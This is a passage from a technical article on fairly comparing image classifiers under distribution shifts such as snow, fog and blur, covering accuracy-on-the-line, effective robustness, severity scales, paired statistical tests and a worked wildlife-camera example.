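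The published sliders for CNS-Bench would allow the same test with generated snow. Dünkel and colleagues needed 10 to 20 minutes of GPU time to generate six scales for one shift, one class and 50 seeds. At that rate, generating 51 scales of snow for all 100 classes would take roughly 140 to 280 GPU hours.

### Changing only the kind of nuisance

The matching test keeps the sampling fixed and changes the kind of nuisance. For example, a program could render a dog in a garden with fog that hides distant objects more than near ones. The tester would then add fog to the clear version of the same picture, using a filter that ignores distance. The dog, the camera and the number of fog levels stay the same.

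Rendered fog and fog added by a filter need to be equally strong, or the stronger one will look like the harder kind. One way to match them is to adjust the filter until people identify the objects equally often in both versions. If classifier F then beats classifier G in the rendered fog but loses to it under the filter, the kind of fog affects the ranking. Testing both fogs at many severity levels and again at five would show whether the effect of the kind of fog depends on how severity is sampled.

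Some nuisances, such as viewpoint, have no counterpart among image corruptions. A filter applied to a photo of a dog can't show the dog's far side, so comparing a viewpoint change with a corruption always changes more than one factor.

### Accuracy on the line

Even on identical images, classifiers start from different clean accuracies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied how far clean accuracy alone predicts accuracy on shifted images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy on the two kinds of image. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line:

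Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = w · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. Fitting the line gives w and b, and R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Clean images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
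| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Satellite pictures | Satellite pictures from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pre-training | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

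On CIFAR-10, models that differed in size, training time or amount of training data stayed on the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift. A developer who improves such a model's clean accuracy can therefore expect better accuracy under these shifts too.

Other shifts don't follow the pattern. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. Models that detected tumors with 95% accuracy in tissue images from the hospitals they were trained on had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative, so that models with better clean accuracy do worse on shifted data.

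Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when a line should appear. It has two classes whose data form round clouds, with centers at μ and −μ. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and moves the centers in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the accuracies approximately satisfy

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy),

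and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. The model also suggests when the line should fail. Pre-training data may contain information about the shift, which can lift a classifier above the line. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a shift that hurts some much more than others.

Selecting test images by one network's mistakes has a similar effect. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues found that classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these photographs, while accuracy rose steeply among better classifiers, so a single straight line fits the results badly. The harmful viewpoints in ImageNet-V were chosen by attacking a ResNet-50, so they may cause the same problem.

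### Effective robustness

If the line fits well, a tester can measure how far a classifier lies above or below it. Write x for a classifier's clean accuracy and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(x).

They fit the line to ordinary classifiers only, using the logit function, which stretches the scale much as the probit does:

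β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

and expit reverses the logit. The fraction x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct label. With w = 1 and b = −0.69, the shift halves those odds.

In their example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Under the baseline that halves the odds of a correct prediction, the first classifier's odds fall from 4 to 2, so its predicted accuracy is 66.7% and its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second classifier's odds fall from 9 to 4.5, so its predicted accuracy is 81.8% and its effective robustness is −5.8 points, although it is still one point more accurate than the first on the shifted images.

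Effective robustness therefore helps explain a result but is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a training method causes. Both measures are needed, as in the case of classifiers trained against adversarial attacks. On a test with neighboring video frames, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points for the ResNet-50s among them.

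The baseline needs clean images of the same classes as the shifted ones. When a test set had fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues used only the matching ImageNet classes. Each severity also needs its own line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy. For CNS-Bench's graffiti effect, Dünkel and colleagues found a steeper line at scale 2.5 than on unshifted images, so the same difference in clean accuracy between two classifiers predicts a larger difference on strongly shifted images.

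### Classifiers with different training data

The baseline works only if the clean test images resemble the training images. ImageNet test images meet this condition for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on captioned pictures from the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models did when the clean test set came from YFCC. A model scores lower on clean images unlike its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on shifted images and makes its actual accuracy on them look better.

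Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two clean accuracies, one for each kind of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

Models trained on images from LAION had an average effective robustness of +5.96 points over four shifted test sets when ImageNet was the only clean test. Adding a second clean test reduced the average to 0.00.

Part of this change was inevitable, because the fit included these models and adding a term to a formula can't make its best fit worse. Models downloaded from OpenCLIP provide better evidence because they were not part of the fit. For those trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but they kept an advantage of 7.5 points on the artworks and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

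CLIP's results on CNS-Bench need the same caution. The large version discussed earlier labels 76.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but 83% of the generated images at scale 2.5. An ImageNet baseline would therefore make it look extremely robust, although its low ImageNet accuracy may be partly due to different training data.

The correction requires knowledge of the training data, so testers can't apply it to models whose developers don't disclose it. It also requires a good fit, and a high R² may not be enough to separate similar classifiers. In one of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, a line with an R² of 0.990 gave accuracies that differed from the true ones by an average of 1.4 points.

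Comparison can also be difficult because many real shifted images have no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer. If agreement on shifted images is linearly related to agreement on clean ones, accuracy on the two sets tends to be linearly related too, so testers can check for that relationship without labelling the shifted images.

### Is there a shared scale of severity?

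A tester needs a common scale for blur and snow to say that a classifier tolerates more of one than the other. Values on the scale should rise as the nuisance gets stronger, equal values should mean equal difficulty in some stated sense, and the scale shouldn't depend on the classifiers being compared. No available scale meets these conditions for blur, snow and viewpoint together.

| Scale | Blur | Snow | Viewpoint |
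|---|---|---|---|
| Physical units | Width in pixels, for a fixed image size | Snowfall or visibility, if the scene is real or simulated | Degrees, with no fixed order from easy to hard |
| Image-quality measures | Suitable | Also count snow that leaves the object visible | Unsuitable, because the pixels no longer line up |
| Human accuracy | Useful once people make mistakes | Useful once people make mistakes | Depends on how long people look |

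Image-quality measures such as PSNR require a clean version of each image, and Becker and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs of bad weather don't have one. Even when a clean version exists, PSNR can be misleading if the corruption warps the image. For ImageNet-C's elastic transformation, PSNR rises from 12.8 decibels at severity level 2 to 18.7 at level 3, which would normally mean that the image was much less distorted. We can't tell from PSNR alone whether the object is easier to recognise or the pixels simply line up better.

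Human accuracy comes closest to a common scale, but it barely changes across mild shifts. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell slowly at first as shifts grew stronger, then faster after a turning point. Classifiers may differ a lot before people start to struggle.

Human tests also take a long time, although testers can sometimes reuse the results. Shen and colleagues found statistically similar human accuracy curves across five types of blur, and also across four types of noise. They suggest first checking whether people can tell two corruptions apart, which takes about five minutes, while a full test takes about five and a half hours. If people can't, one set of human results may serve for both.

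Matching shifts by a classifier's own accuracy makes that classifier equally robust to all of them by definition. This would happen to ResNet-50, for instance, if the amounts of snow and blur were chosen so that each lowered its accuracy by ten points. Using the average accuracy of several other classifiers would reduce the problem, but any weaknesses they share would still affect the scale.

Comparing classifiers on a single shift, such as snow, doesn't require a common severity scale, because renumbering the severities doesn't change which classifier is more accurate at a given amount of snow.

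### Paired images and dependent results

All classifiers should see the same source images, with the same random snow or noise. The tester can then use the paired difference between two classifiers. If only F is right on p of n images, and only G is right on q, the difference in accuracy is (p − q)/n, and its standard error is

√[p + q − (p − q)²/n] / n.

Suppose classifiers F and G are tested on the same 1,000 images, and F labels 800 correctly while G labels 780. Only F is right on 50 images, and only G is right on 30. F leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9 and a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.7. Treating the two results as independent would double the standard error to 1.8 and widen the interval, which would run from −1.6 to 5.6.

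Results at different severities are not independent either. A husky that is hard to recognise at level 2 is probably hard at level 3 too, so 1,000 photographs at five levels carry less information than 5,000 different photographs. For average accuracy over m levels, the equivalent number of independent images is roughly

nm / [1 + (m − 1)r],

where r is the average correlation between results for the same photograph. With r = 0.6, the 5,000 results are worth about 1,470 independent ones.

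Test images made from the same source photograph are not independent, and the bootstrap allows for this when estimating the uncertainty of scores. The tester repeatedly samples the source photographs with replacement, keeps every classifier's answers at every level for each photograph drawn, and recalculates the scores. The spread of these scores shows their uncertainty. For rendered views, the tester should draw objects instead of photographs, because views of the same object are not independent. For CNS-Bench, the tester should draw at least all images with the same class and seed together, since the same starting image can appear under several shifts.

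Comparing many classifiers on many shifts can produce false differences by chance. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, so testing every pair on 14 shifts takes 630 comparisons. If all ten were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still find about 31 differences. Holm's method, a standard correction, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/630, the next smallest with 0.05/629, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

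The corrected comparisons also give a range for each rank. If F is one of ten classifiers, and two of the others are clearly better and five are clearly worse, F ranks between third and fifth. These ranges account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Showing that one architecture is better than another also requires several training runs of each.

### What the filter removed

A filter for unrecognisable images can change a comparison, so a tester should report how many images the filter removes at each level. CNS-Bench's filter dropped whole sequences, so the benchmark has the same number of images at every scale, and these totals don't show how many images failed the filter at each one.

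Accuracy on the removed images also matters. Suppose a filter removes 300 of 1,000 snow images and F labels 560 of the remaining 700 correctly, or 80%. If all 300 removed images were valid, F's accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Running F on the removed images and having people check whether a sample of them is valid would narrow that range. If F leads G with the filter but trails without it, the report should give both results.

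### A reporting procedure

A comparison of classifiers should include:

1. Clean accuracy, on images from the same source and classes as the shifted ones.
2. The full accuracy curve for each shift, with the number of images at each level and a measured severity where a suitable measure exists.
3. The range and weights behind any average.
4. Accuracy under the worst conditions, and whether the tester searched for them separately for each classifier.
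5. What is known about the training data, especially any images that resemble the test.
6. The share of images that people can recognise at each level, how long they looked, and the results with and without any filter.
7. Paired intervals for the differences and a range for each rank.

*VanillaBench* (2026) offers a useful example of fair comparison from research on adversarial attacks. It calculates the best and median clean accuracy of ordinary models, both with and without those that had extra training data. It also records the best accuracy available by each year, so that readers don't compare an old robust model with a much newer ordinary one.

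As an invented example, take two classifiers for a fixed outdoor camera that identifies animals. The tester collects photographs from the site and measures accuracy in percent:

| Condition | F | G | Share of images, whole year | Share of images, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 92 | 88 | 70 | 30 |
| Light snow | 89 | 86 | 15 | 30 |
| Heavy snow | 60 | 73 | 5 | 25 |
| Dusk | 75 | 77 | 10 | 15 |

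Over the whole year, classifier F is right about 88% of the time and classifier G about 86%. In winter, G leads by 82% to 81%. In heavy snow, G leads by 13 points, but that estimate comes from only 200 photographs. G alone is right on 40 of them and F alone on 14, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 20 points. If volunteers can name the animal in nearly all of these photographs, most of F's mistakes on them are real failures.

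F is the better choice if every mistake is equally serious and the camera runs all year. If the owner needs at least 70% accuracy in every condition, F is unsuitable because its accuracy in heavy snow is only 60%. G's measured accuracy in heavy snow is 73%, which meets the requirement, but with 200 photographs the interval extends down to about 67%, so the owner should collect more pictures in heavy snow before relying on it.
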